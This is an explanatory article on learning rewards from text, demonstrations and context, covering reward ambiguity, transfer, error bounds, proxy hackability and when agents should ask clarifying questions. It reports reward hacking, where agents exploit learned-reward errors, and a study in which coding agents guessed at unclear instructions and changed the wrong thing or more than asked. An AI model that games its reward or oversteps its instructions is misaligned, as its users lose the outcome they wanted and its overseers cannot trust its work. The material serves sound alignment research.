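If data source f reveals everything about the reward that source g does (f ≤ g), adding g to unlimited data from f does not reduce the ambiguity. For example, someone who already has the full ranking of outcomes learns nothing new from being told which is worst. Skalse and colleagues find that, in a fixed environment, most of the sources they studied leave similar kinds of ambiguity, so combining them has limited benefit. They suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

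Text and demonstrations are more likely to complement each other, because the instruction specifies the colour of the L and a recording shows what happened to the blue blocks.

### Using the reward in a new environment

So far, the agent has used the learned reward in the environment that produced the data. A new environment may have different *dynamics*, the probabilities that each action leads to each next state. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a change can make a learned reward useless.

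For example, suppose a robot pushes a block off a ledge. In training, the block lands in a box half the time and on the floor half the time. The true reward is 1 for the box and 0 for the floor, but the data reveal only that a push is worth 0.5 on average. Many other reward functions fit:

| Reward for box, floor | Average in training (50% in the box) | Average in new environment (90% in the box) |
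|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 (true) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| −9, 10 | 0.5 | −7.1 |

The training data provide only one equation for two unknown rewards, so the average in the new environment can be any number. The theorem extends this result to every action whose dynamics have changed. It covers any source that reveals rewards only as averages over the possible next states, including demonstrations under all three standard models of an expert.

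Even a small change in the dynamics can reverse what the agent should do. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other three directions work the same way. These two reward functions, with numbers chosen here to match their description, cannot be told apart on that grid:

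| Actual movement | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both R₁ and R₂, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left earns an average of −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. On a grid that isn't slippery, the agent always moves in the direction it tries to go, so R₁ rewards going right and R₂ rewards going left.

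The theorem assumes that a reward may depend on the state an action leads to, as well as on the starting state and the action. If the reward can depend only on the starting state and the action, a push has a single reward of 0.5 wherever the block lands, and the theorem no longer applies. But this restriction helps only if the true reward also has that form. Here it doesn't, because the author cares where the block lands, so a fixed reward of 0.5 would be wrong in the new environment.

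Changing the discount factor can cause similar trouble when a reward includes potential shaping. Suppose a detour passes through a state with a potential of 100 and γ is 0.9. Shaping adds 90 to the reward for entering that state and subtracts 100 from the reward for leaving it. These cancel after discounting, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. If someone reuses the reward with γ = 0.8, the detour gains 90 − 0.8 × 100 = 10, which can make it the best route solely because of the shaping. Skalse and Abate prove that any change of discount factor can have such effects, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes.

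Later work is more encouraging about rewards that depend only on the state and the action. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) studied experts whose choices include some randomness. They proved that a reward learned from one expert transfers approximately to environments with similar dynamics. They also proved that a reward that closely fits two experts with the same goal transfers to any dynamics if the experts' environments differ enough.

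The block on the ledge shows why the difference matters, although its reward has a different form. A second environment provides a second equation. If the block lands in the box 90% of the time there and the average reward is 0.9, the only solution is a reward of 1 for the box and 0 for the floor. If the block lands in the box 51% of the time instead, the two equations are nearly the same, and an error of 0.01 in the measured average changes the estimated reward for the box by 0.5. At 90%, the same error changes the estimate by only 0.0125.

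Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example where the reward learned from two experts is the exact opposite of the true one. The actions in both experts' environments have little or no effect on where the agent goes, so either reward fits the experts' behaviour almost equally well. In a new environment where the actions do matter, the learned reward leads to a poor policy. In experiments on a windy grid, they learned rewards from one expert facing a north wind and another facing an east wind. The rewards carried over better to a south wind when the winds were stronger, which made the two experts' environments more different.

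In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm chooses the environment for the expert's next demonstration. It first goes through the available environments in turn, then repeatedly picks the one that should add the most information. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn rewards that transferred equally well. The method assumes a finite set of states and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, so the result provides little evidence about robots that work from camera images.

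The transfer theorem is less of a concern for a text reward that scores the state the agent has reached. Such a reward model scores a block in the box and a block on the floor separately, so the difference is not lost in an average. For example, AGILE's reward model remained useful after red squares in its environment became immovable.

A change in the environment can make a different matching state the nearest. In the case where the 99 acceptable states are six steps away and the bad one is ten, a new obstacle might add five steps to every route to an acceptable state. The return there would fall from 0.941 to 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.895, below the 0.904 for the bad state. The best policy would then end in the bad state every time, even though the sentence, the reward model and the author's wishes have not changed.

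## How small a reward error must be

The conditions for harmless ambiguity require a learned reward to give exactly the same result as the true one. Every real reward model makes some errors, but many do little harm. The usual measure of this harm is *regret*, the true return lost by following the learned policy instead of the best one.

### Rare states and the average error

Developers usually test a reward model by its average error on a set of states. Call this average ε, and suppose one kind of state makes up a share p of the set. If the model is right about everything else, all the error falls on that kind of state:

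p × (error on that kind of state) = ε

The error there can therefore be as large as ε/p. With ε = 0.01 and p = 0.001, the bound is 10. Rewards between 0 and 1 can't be wrong by more than 1, so this bound gives no information. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 on these states requires an ε of 0.0001.

| Share of the data (p) | Largest possible error at ε = 0.01 | ε needed for an error of at most 0.1 |
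|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 10 (no information) | 0.0001 |

Suppose one test state in 1,000 shows an L of orange blocks, and the model always misclassifies the blocks as red. This mistake adds only 0.001 to the average error. But if the orange L is the quickest one to build, training leads the agent to build it in every episode, so every episode ends with the wrong result.

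When a goal is given as text, test labels based only on that text also miss any conditions its author left unstated. The results below use the error relative to what the author wants, which can be much larger than the error measured against those labels.

### When a low average error is enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call low average error combined with high regret an *error-regret mismatch*. They prove that a low enough error prevents this mismatch, but that for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions allow it.

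In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri defines regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. A reward model's error is an average over state-action pairs, as a share of the true reward's range. Fluri calls a data distribution *safe*, for a given ε and regret limit, if every policy that is optimal for a reward model with an average error of at most ε has regret below the limit.

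If the data include every state-action pair with some probability, a small enough ε makes them safe for any limit above 0. It is enough that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × p_min × regret limit

where p_min is the share of the rarest pair in the data. Halving that share halves the permitted error, as with ε/p. In the worst case, no condition of this kind could permit an error more than √2 times as large.

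The small grid with three red and two blue blocks has 531,300 arrangements. Even if the data covered them all equally and the other factors were as favourable as possible, a regret limit of 0.1 would require an average error below 0.1/(√2 × 531,300), or about 0.00000013. For a model that answers yes or no, that is less than one mistake in 7.5 million answers, a rate too low for anyone to confirm by labelling images by hand.

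In the negative result, data are unsafe for a fixed ε if some policy has regret at or above the limit and its state-action pairs make up less than ε of the data. For example, suppose ε is 0.01 and the pairs a bad policy visits make up 0.5% of the data. A reward model could be right about the other 99.5% and give the highest reward to everything the bad policy does. The model's average error would be at most 0.005, but the bad policy would be optimal under it. No threshold works for all data, because for any ε there can be data in which a bad policy's pairs make up less than ε of the total.

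Collecting different data doesn't always help. Every data distribution is unsafe if there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two of them share a state-action pair. With ε = 0.01 and 100 such policies, at least one policy's state-action pairs must make up no more than 1% of the data, because the policies don't overlap. Fluri argues that chatbots come close to this situation, because a harmful answer can be written in countless ways, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space.

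The argument is weaker for an agent in the grid world. Policies with no pair in common must take different actions in the starting state, and the agent has only six actions, so there can be at most six such policies. This result therefore applies only if ε is at least 1/6.

A bound that depends on the rarest pair also covers states the agent may never visit. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) instead multiplies the error on the training data by a coefficient for how far the trained policy's outputs depart from those data. The coefficient is large only if the policy produces outputs that are rare in the training data, but nobody can compute it before training the policy.

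### What a penalty for straying changes

Many systems use a form of *regularization* that penalizes the policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, such as one that copies demonstrations. Fluri and colleagues prove a positive and a negative result for this case too.

The positive result again requires the data to cover every pair, and the reference policy must not already be the best choice under the true reward and the penalty. A small enough error then guarantees less regret than the reference policy has, which is weaker than guaranteeing that regret stays below any limit one chooses.

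The negative result concerns a policy that always chooses the same action in a given state and has the worst possible return. The data are unsafe if this policy's state-action pairs make up at most ε/(1 + C) of the data, where C depends on the environment, the penalty and the regret limit. With ε = 0.01 and C = 9, that share is 0.1%. The penalty makes the condition harder to meet because the mistaken reward must be large enough to outweigh the penalty.

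A text reward with a fixed maximum limits how much reward a wrong outcome can get. If the reward model answers yes or no, that limit is 1, so a strong enough penalty for departing from the reference policy will keep the agent away from the wrong outcome. The same penalty also keeps the agent away from intended outcomes that the reference policy rarely reaches.

### How much weight the worst case deserves

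Fluri cautions that this is a worst-case analysis. It counts data as unsafe if even one possible reward model fails, however unlikely training is to produce that model, and deep learning often does better than its worst case. AGILE's results support this. Its reward model was trained on only a tiny share of the goal states, so the theorems gave no guarantee, yet the agent usually built the right shape in episodes with four blocks.

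However, an agent doesn't encounter a reward model's errors at random. Training moves it towards whatever scores highly, as with the robot arm whose reward rose though it never put the nut on the peg. The theorems are best read as a limit on what a test score can prove, not as a prediction of how often training will fail.

What the agent tends to do at the start matters as well. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied a simplified language model that answers a single prompt. They proved that reward errors barely affect training for a limited time if they concern only outputs that the initial policy rarely produces. To keep the trained policy within 0.05 of the one that the true reward would produce, it is enough that

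initial probability of the affected outputs ≤ 0.1 × e^(−10T)

where T is the training time, the errors are at most 1, and the vectors that describe the outputs have a length of at most 1. (The distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event.) At T = 1 the affected outputs may have a probability of 0.0000045, and at T = 2 only 0.0000000002. The guarantee therefore fades quickly as training continues, although the real effect may grow more slowly.

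Shang and colleagues also found that some reward errors help a policy learn. A policy can get stuck on mediocre outputs that it already produces often, so giving these too little reward can speed up learning. Rewarding partly correct outputs can hold a policy back if it is much more likely to produce those than fully correct ones. A progress score that gives near misses a high reward carries this risk even when it describes the state accurately.

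The size of the largest error doesn't determine the outcome either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two learned rewards on five possible outputs. In both cases, the largest overestimate is 0.9 and the average true reward starts at 0.31. The first learned reward overrates two poor outputs that are initially rare. As optimization gets stronger, the average true reward rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. The second overrates a poor output that is already common, and the average true reward falls from the start, so stopping early would help only in the first case.

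People can also be misled when they use a reward model to choose among trained policies. They often rely on a correlation between the model's scores and real success. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculated how far the highest-scoring policy for each task can fall short of the best one at a given correlation r. With K policies, the correlation guarantees nothing unless 1 − r² is below about 2.92/K. A correlation of 0.9 reaches this limit at about 15 policies. None of 51 correlations from eleven papers on robot evaluation guaranteed a choice within five percentage points of the best, and even the highest correlation, 0.995, allowed a loss of 14.4 points. These are also worst-case losses, not typical ones.

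### Leaving things out of the reward

A short sentence leaves out part of what its author values, which is a different error from judging a state wrongly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) asks when it is safe to train on a reward simplified in this way, or *proxy*. It calls a proxy and the true reward *hackable* if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising its return can never lower the true return.

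In their example, a robot cleans any selection of three rooms, and its reward is the sum of the values of the clean rooms:

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The omitted room is worth no more than either of the others |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone beats the other two rooms under the proxy, but they are worth twice as much |
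| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any single room |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom beat the kitchen under the proxy, but are worth 2.5 against 3 |

Skalse and colleagues conclude, as a rule of thumb, that a reward can safely leave things out if all of them together matter less than any single thing it includes.

The same rule applies to the red L. Suppose the author values the L at 10 and each of the four blue blocks left in place at 1, but the sentence mentions only the L. Building the L and moving all four blue blocks is worth 10, more than the 4 for leaving everything alone, so the omission passes the test. If each blue block left in place is worth 3, leaving everything alone is worth 12, and the agent makes things worse if it moves all four to build the L. Passing the test doesn't guarantee a good result, since in the first case the agent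 may move all the blue blocks and get 10 when 14 was possible.

These examples involve fixed outcomes, but a policy's outcomes usually depend partly on chance, and then almost no simplification avoids reversing the author's ranking of some policies. Suppose the author values an L in the corner at 1 and any other L at 0.9, and the reward model gives 1 for both. One policy builds an L away from the corner in 95% of episodes, for a true value of 0.855. Another builds one in the corner in 90% of episodes, for a true value of 0.9. The reward model ranks the first policy higher, though the author would prefer the second.

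Skalse and colleagues study environments with finitely many states and actions. They prove that when the agent may use any policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies equally. The result still holds if the agent is limited to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones, because the proof needs only a range of policies in which every small change to the action probabilities is allowed.

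With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward exists, provided the policies' *visit counts* (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition, which the original theorem lacked.

Nearly every text reward is hackable under the definition these results use, because the definition counts every reversal, however small or unlikely, and hardly any sentence ranks all policies as its author would. In the corner example, the loss from the reversal is 0.045. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to *reward hacking*, in which the learned reward rises while the true objective stays low or falls. They suggest ignoring reversals whose loss is below some chosen amount. It is therefore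 more useful to judge a text reward by the value of what the sentence omits than by whether it omits anything.

### Extreme errors

The average error is also a poor guide to the size of the largest errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as the true value plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. The paper examines whether a penalty on *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far a policy's probabilities have moved from their starting point, protects against such errors.

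It doesn't, because a policy can raise its average reward by producing an extreme score very occasionally. Raising the probability of a reward above t to 1/t adds about 1 or more to the average. The table shows the cost if that probability was originally 1/t³ (a heavy tail) or e^(−t) (a light one):

| Extreme reward t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail | Rényi cost, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
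| 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.00 | 13.8 |

As the reward gets more extreme, the KL cost stays near 1 with the light tail but shrinks towards zero with the heavy tail. At t = 1,000, only one output in 1,000 has to be extreme, so the true value need not improve at all.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, instead propose a penalty on *Rényi divergence*, which more heavily penalizes making a very rare output common. The last column uses the order-2 version, which grows with t. They prove that such a penalty keeps the gain from extreme errors finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards.

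Kwa and colleagues also show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. Independence is a strong assumption. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every true value but is large only for mediocre outputs. Selecting for ever higher scores then brings no improvement, because mediocre outputs with large positive errors outnumber good outputs among the top scores.

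In tests of two open reward models for language, rewards were mostly consistent with light tails. A search for inputs with extreme scores also found little to exploit. A policy that used the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it can't rule out rarer extremes.

Most text rewards in robotics, including verdicts and CLIP's similarity score, have a maximum, so errors can't inflate them without limit. Wrong outcomes can still dominate, however. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each outcome's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Training on a yes-or-no reward model therefore raises the probability of every accepted outcome by the same factor. In the earlier example, the agent starts with 1% successes, and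 the model accepts every success and 5% of the failures. About one accepted outcome in six is a success. If the policy can adjust each outcome's probability freely, training leaves that share unchanged, so the success rate can't pass 17% even with a very weak penalty.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) adapts the idea of a heavy tail to scores between 0 and 1, where it means that many outputs score close to the maximum. For a text reward, the important question is how many of the top-scoring states its author would accept.

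Limiting a reward can also make an agent ignore important differences between outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent, which has no reason to care about huge gains or losses if its reward has upper and lower limits. Similarly, an agent that receives a verdict of 0 for both an unfinished L and a broken robot arm has no reason to prefer the unfinished L.

### Choosing for the worst reward that fits

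Instead of demanding a smaller error, an algorithm can limit the damage from not knowing the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the *feasible set*, which contains every reward function that fits the data. The framework of sources and uses asks only whether the differences within such a set matter. Lazzati and Metelli calculate how much they matter, in three steps:

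1. For each possible decision, work out the loss under every reward function in the set.
2. Note the largest of these losses.
3. Choose the decision whose largest loss is smallest.

The remaining loss is the *uninformativeness* of the data for that decision. In their experiment, the algorithm had to estimate how strongly a person, Alice, preferred one route past balls, squares and triangles to another. The true figure was 0.39, but six pieces of evidence about her preferences, including one demonstration and several comparisons, left every figure from −0.62 to 1.02 possible. The cautious answer is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An algorithm that picked any reward function from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes both negative and positive figures, the evidence didn't establish which route Alice preferred, and choosing the midpoint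 doesn't resolve this.

Their framework accepts any evidence that someone can write as a restriction on the reward function, which could include a sentence, although they don't analyse text. Suppose the instruction for the red L fits an author who doesn't care about the blue blocks and another who wants them left alone. With invented values, the regrets might be:

| Decision | Author doesn't care | Author wants them left alone | Largest regret |
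|---|---|---|---|
| Quick L, one blue block moved | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Slower L, no blue block moved | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| No L | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The cautious agent builds the slower L, which avoids a loss of 0.6 if the author cared about the blue blocks and loses only 0.1 if the author didn't.

How much regret the cautious choice can leave depends on which authors count as possible. Suppose the author might accept only one of the 64 compact Ls in the small grid, and it could be any of them. That L has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0. Choosing among all 64 at random gives the best guarantee, but it still leaves a regret of 63/64, or 0.98. The cautious choice is therefore almost useless if every conceivable unstated condition is allowed. If too few are allowed, the true one may be left out, and the guarantee no longer holds.

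Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, limit the set differently. They allow every true reward that has a correlation r with the learned one on the states and actions of a reference policy. The new policy's improvement over the reference is then at least

r·E − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E²)

Here E is the rise in the learned reward, and χ² measures how far the new policy's states and actions depart from the reference. Both rewards are in units of their standard deviation under the reference policy. Suppose E is 1:

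| Correlation r | Departure χ² | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 4 | −0.24 (possible loss) |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.20 |

A correlation of 0.8 is high enough for a policy that stays close to the reference policy but too low for one that moves further away. The correlation places no limit on how low the reward can be in states the reference policy never visits, so an agent that relies on it must avoid those states. If the reference policy has never built an L, the agent has no safe way to build one, however clear the instruction is.

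Lazzati and Metelli accept that some problems have no good cautious answer. When the largest loss is still too high, they advise collecting more feedback if any is available, or otherwise accepting a guarantee weaker than a worst-case one.

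## Adding demonstrations, context or questions to the text

When even the most cautious choice risks too large a loss, the agent's remaining option is to find out more about what the author wants. It can learn this from a demonstration, from the surroundings and the author's choice of words, or by asking a question. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on combined sources shows that a second source can remove some of the ambiguity the first leaves.

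### Using the text to decide what a demonstration shows

In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) studied a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A demonstration that curves around the laptop may also move away from the person, so a reward model trained on a few recordings can learn to avoid the person instead of the laptop. The instruction "stay away from the laptop" would resolve this ambiguity, but an ordinary reward network can still rely on the person's position if it fits the recordings.

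The state consists of 19 numbers, which give the position and rotation of the gripper, the positions of the laptop and the person, and the height of the table. The method uses the instruction to tell the reward model which of these numbers to ignore:

1. GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of the state, and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. These marks are the *mask*.
2. During training, the method adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn.
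3. It penalises the reward model for any change in the reward that results.

The full training objective is

loss = IRL loss + λ × masking loss

masking loss = average over demonstrations of Σ |r(s with noise in j, c) − r(s, c)|

The IRL loss is the usual inverse reinforcement learning loss, which is low when the demonstrated paths have high rewards compared with alternatives. The sum covers every state s in a demonstration and every irrelevant number j, and λ weights the penalty. If the reward for a state is 0.40 and adding noise to the person's position raises it to 0.55, the masking loss grows by 0.15. The method doesn't perturb the laptop's position because it is relevant.

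A simpler method, *explicit masking*, sets every irrelevant number to zero. If GPT-4o marks the laptop as irrelevant by mistake, the reward model can't use the laptop's position. With the penalty, the reward model can still learn to use that position if the demonstrations provide enough evidence.

Hwang and colleagues simulated people who cared about up to five features, such as the distance to the laptop and the angle of the mug. A person could seek, avoid or ignore each feature, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences. They scored each method by how often its learned reward picked the better of two new paths. Explicit masking needed up to 33% more demonstrations than Masked IRL to do equally well. LC-RL, a method modelled on *From Language to Goals* that uses the instruction without a mask, needed up to 4.7 times as many as Masked IRL. With GPT-4o's imperfect masks, explicit masking did poorly,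 while Masked IRL still did better than LC-RL.

If the instruction is just "stay away", GPT-5 first rewrites it by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and proposing commands that would explain the difference. If several commands fit, the method trains on all of them.

To test this step, the researchers removed either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table") from instructions for six simple preferences. GPT-5's proposals included the right command 76.4% of the time. The masks improved too, though not in every respect:

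| Instruction | Marked numbers that matter | Numbers that matter and are marked | F1 (combined score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53.1% | 91.0% | 0.670 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5 | 70.5% | 88.2% | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 78.9% | 100% | 0.882 |

On new preferences, Masked IRL with rewritten instructions scored 21.4% higher than LC-RL with ambiguous ones. That figure combines the effects of the mask and the rewriting. It also somewhat overstates the gain a user could expect, because the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of rewriting, which a user couldn't have identified without already knowing the right commands.

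For a real robot arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The experiment then used the learned reward to pick the highest-scoring path from a recorded set. The reward's regret was 44.8% lower than LC-RL's with GPT-4o's masks and 59.4% lower with perfect masks. No agent was trained on the reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would learn to follow paths that the reward wrongly favours.

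Comparing the demonstration with the shortest path reveals a condition only if the shortest path would break it. If the laptop is far from both paths, the demonstration contains no evidence about it. Masking also works less well when the instruction leaves a condition unstated. For "build an L-like shape from red blocks", a language model would probably mark the blue blocks as irrelevant, and training would then discourage the reward model from learning that the demonstrator always walked around them.

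### Inferring conditions from the surroundings

An agent can infer some unstated conditions from its surroundings. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. Nobody has to tell a visitor not to knock it down, because someone must have cared enough to make the effort of building it.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the shortest path. RLSP considers everything Alice might have done before the robot arrived and looks for the reward function that makes the present state most likely:

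p(present state | reward) = Σ over possible pasts of p(past | reward)

The robot then maximises a weighted sum of this inferred reward and the one Alice specified.

A simplified calculation shows why the intact vase is informative. Suppose that someone who doesn't care about the vase breaks it on 20% of walks through the room, and someone who cares never does. If both kinds of person are equally likely at first and the vase survives ten of Alice's walks, the probability that she cares is 1/(1 + 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 90%.

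Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with a robot that followed only the specified reward and one that also received a penalty for changing anything:

| Situation | Specified reward only | Penalty for changes | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | Breaks it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Vase and a moving toy train | Causes damage | Breaks the train to stop it moving | Avoids both |
| Apples in a basket, no task given | Acts arbitrarily | Does nothing | Picks more apples |
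| Train needs a battery, but Alice doesn't say so | Lets it stop | Lets it stop | Supplies the battery |
| Vase far from Alice's own path | Breaks it | Avoids it | Breaks it |

In the last row, the vase stands where Alice had no reason to walk, but it is on the robot's route. Even someone who didn't care about the vase would never have broken it on Alice's walks, so the probability that she cares stays at 50% however many walks she takes. RLSP therefore gives the vase almost no value and the robot breaks it, although Alice may care about it as much as before. When the researchers withheld Alice's starting position from RLSP, its inference also covered routes past the vase, and the robot avoided the vase.

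The inference can also fail in the opposite direction. In the grid world, a program scatters the blue blocks at random, so an agent that assumed a person had arranged them would protect positions that nobody chose.

RLSP requires a model of how the world works, a set of features that might matter and the length of time Alice has been acting. If it is given 100 steps and the basket holds two apples, it infers that she has little interest in apples. Considering every possible past is feasible only in small grids, so a follow-up paper, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, uses learned features to extend the idea to more complex tasks. Someone must also choose how to weigh the inferred reward against the reward from the instruction, because the inferred reward tends to favour leaving things as they are and the instruction usually requires a change.

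### Inferring preferences from the choice of words

An author's wording can reveal more than its literal content. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) gave people preferences over eight features of flights, such as price and airline. In each round, they told a partner which of three flights they wanted. Asking for "the JetBlue flight" identifies a flight and also suggests that the speaker cares about the airline.

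Their model assumes that speakers do some of both:

p(words | reward) = α · p(words that identify the best flight) + (1 − α) · p(words that describe the reward)

Suppose the JetBlue flight is the cheapest. Half of users like JetBlue, and the other half care only about price. Users of both kinds say "the JetBlue flight" half the time when identifying the flight. When describing their preferences, those who like JetBlue say it 90% of the time, and those who care about price 10% of the time. With α = 0.5, the overall probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, so a user who says "the JetBlue flight" has a 70% chance of liking JetBlue. The choice of flight alone would leave that chance at 50%, because both kinds of user would choose it.

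On new sets of three flights, the model's inferred reward picked the user's best flight 59.1% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Accuracy was 52.8% when the model used only the flight that the words identified, and 57.8% when it used only the description. Lin and colleagues tested the models on the 91 games in which the human pairs had scored highest, so results may be worse for less skilful speakers.

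The same reasoning applies to what an author leaves out. Suppose 30% of the people who ask for a red L want the blue blocks left alone. If 90% of them would mention it, an instruction without that condition lowers the probability that its author wants this to 4%. If only 40% would mention it, the probability falls only to 20%. As Shah and colleagues note, people easily forget preferences that their environment already satisfies. An omission is therefore weaker evidence about things people take for granted than about things they usually mention.

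### When a question is worth its cost

An agent that is still 20% sure of an unstated condition can ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate the net value of a question as

net value = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now − cost of asking

Suppose an agent is told to "put the bat on the shelf", there is a 70% probability that the author means the baseball bat, and shelving the wrong object loses 1 point. If the agent acts without asking, its best choice is the baseball bat, with an expected loss of 0.3 points. A truthful answer would remove this loss, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than 0.3 points. If the wrong choice loses 10 points, this threshold rises to 3 points.

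The calculation changes if the agent has a cautious alternative. With the values used earlier for the red L, the quick L loses 0.6 if the author wanted the blue blocks left alone, and the slower L loses 0.1 if the author didn't care:

| Probability that the author wants them left alone | Expected loss, quick L | Expected loss, slower L | Value of asking, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.012 | 0.098 | 0.012 |
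| 14% | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.084 |
| 20% | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 50% | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 90% | 0.540 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The value of asking is the smaller of the two expected losses. If asking adds a loss of 0.06, the agent should ask at 14% and 20% but not at 50%, where it is most uncertain about the author. An agent that asks whenever its uncertainty is high would waste the author's time at 50%, because the slower L is already a good enough choice. Similarly, *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no informational value if no answer would change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its later actions.

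In reward learning, the author may have to answer a question only once, before training, and every later use of the policy benefits. If the burden of answering is 0.5 and the benefit is 0.08 per use, the total benefit exceeds the burden by the seventh use.

Asking a question can be unnecessary when mistakes are easy to correct. If the author can have a moved block put back for a penalty of 0.15, building the quick L has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, which is less than the 0.06 penalty for asking. But correcting an agent that has trained on the wrong reward may mean training it again, which favours asking first.

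Dong and colleagues tested the rule in guessing games, where naming an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. With a penalty of 0.05 points per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 using the rule and 3.65 using the best alternative, which was tuned for that penalty. With a penalty of 0.20, the rule scored −0.96, worse than the 0 for never asking. The rule relies on the model's own probabilities, which were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

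*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule to household tasks, such as making an omelette, for simulated users with unstated preferences. Given examples of other users' preferences, the agent satisfied 56% to 59% of a user's preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, the agent satisfied 50% to 52%, so information about other users also helped.

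### Whether current models ask

Without such a rule, models often notice that a request is unclear and answer it anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether such a question was ambiguous, most models recognised that it was, often 60% to 80% of the time. When asked only to answer, they sought clarification in about 5% of cases at most. The recognition figures somewhat overstate the models' ability to detect ambiguity, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also old by late 2026.

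Newer agents still tend to guess when instructions are unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 2,208 software maintenance instructions, many of them unclear about the action or its target. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or more than they should have. They were almost as willing to act when there were signs that the command would affect a live system. The tests ran with confirmation prompts switched off, which may have made guessing more likely.

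More reasoning does not reliably help either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at its higher reasoning settings. They suggest that it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to consider whether it needed more information.

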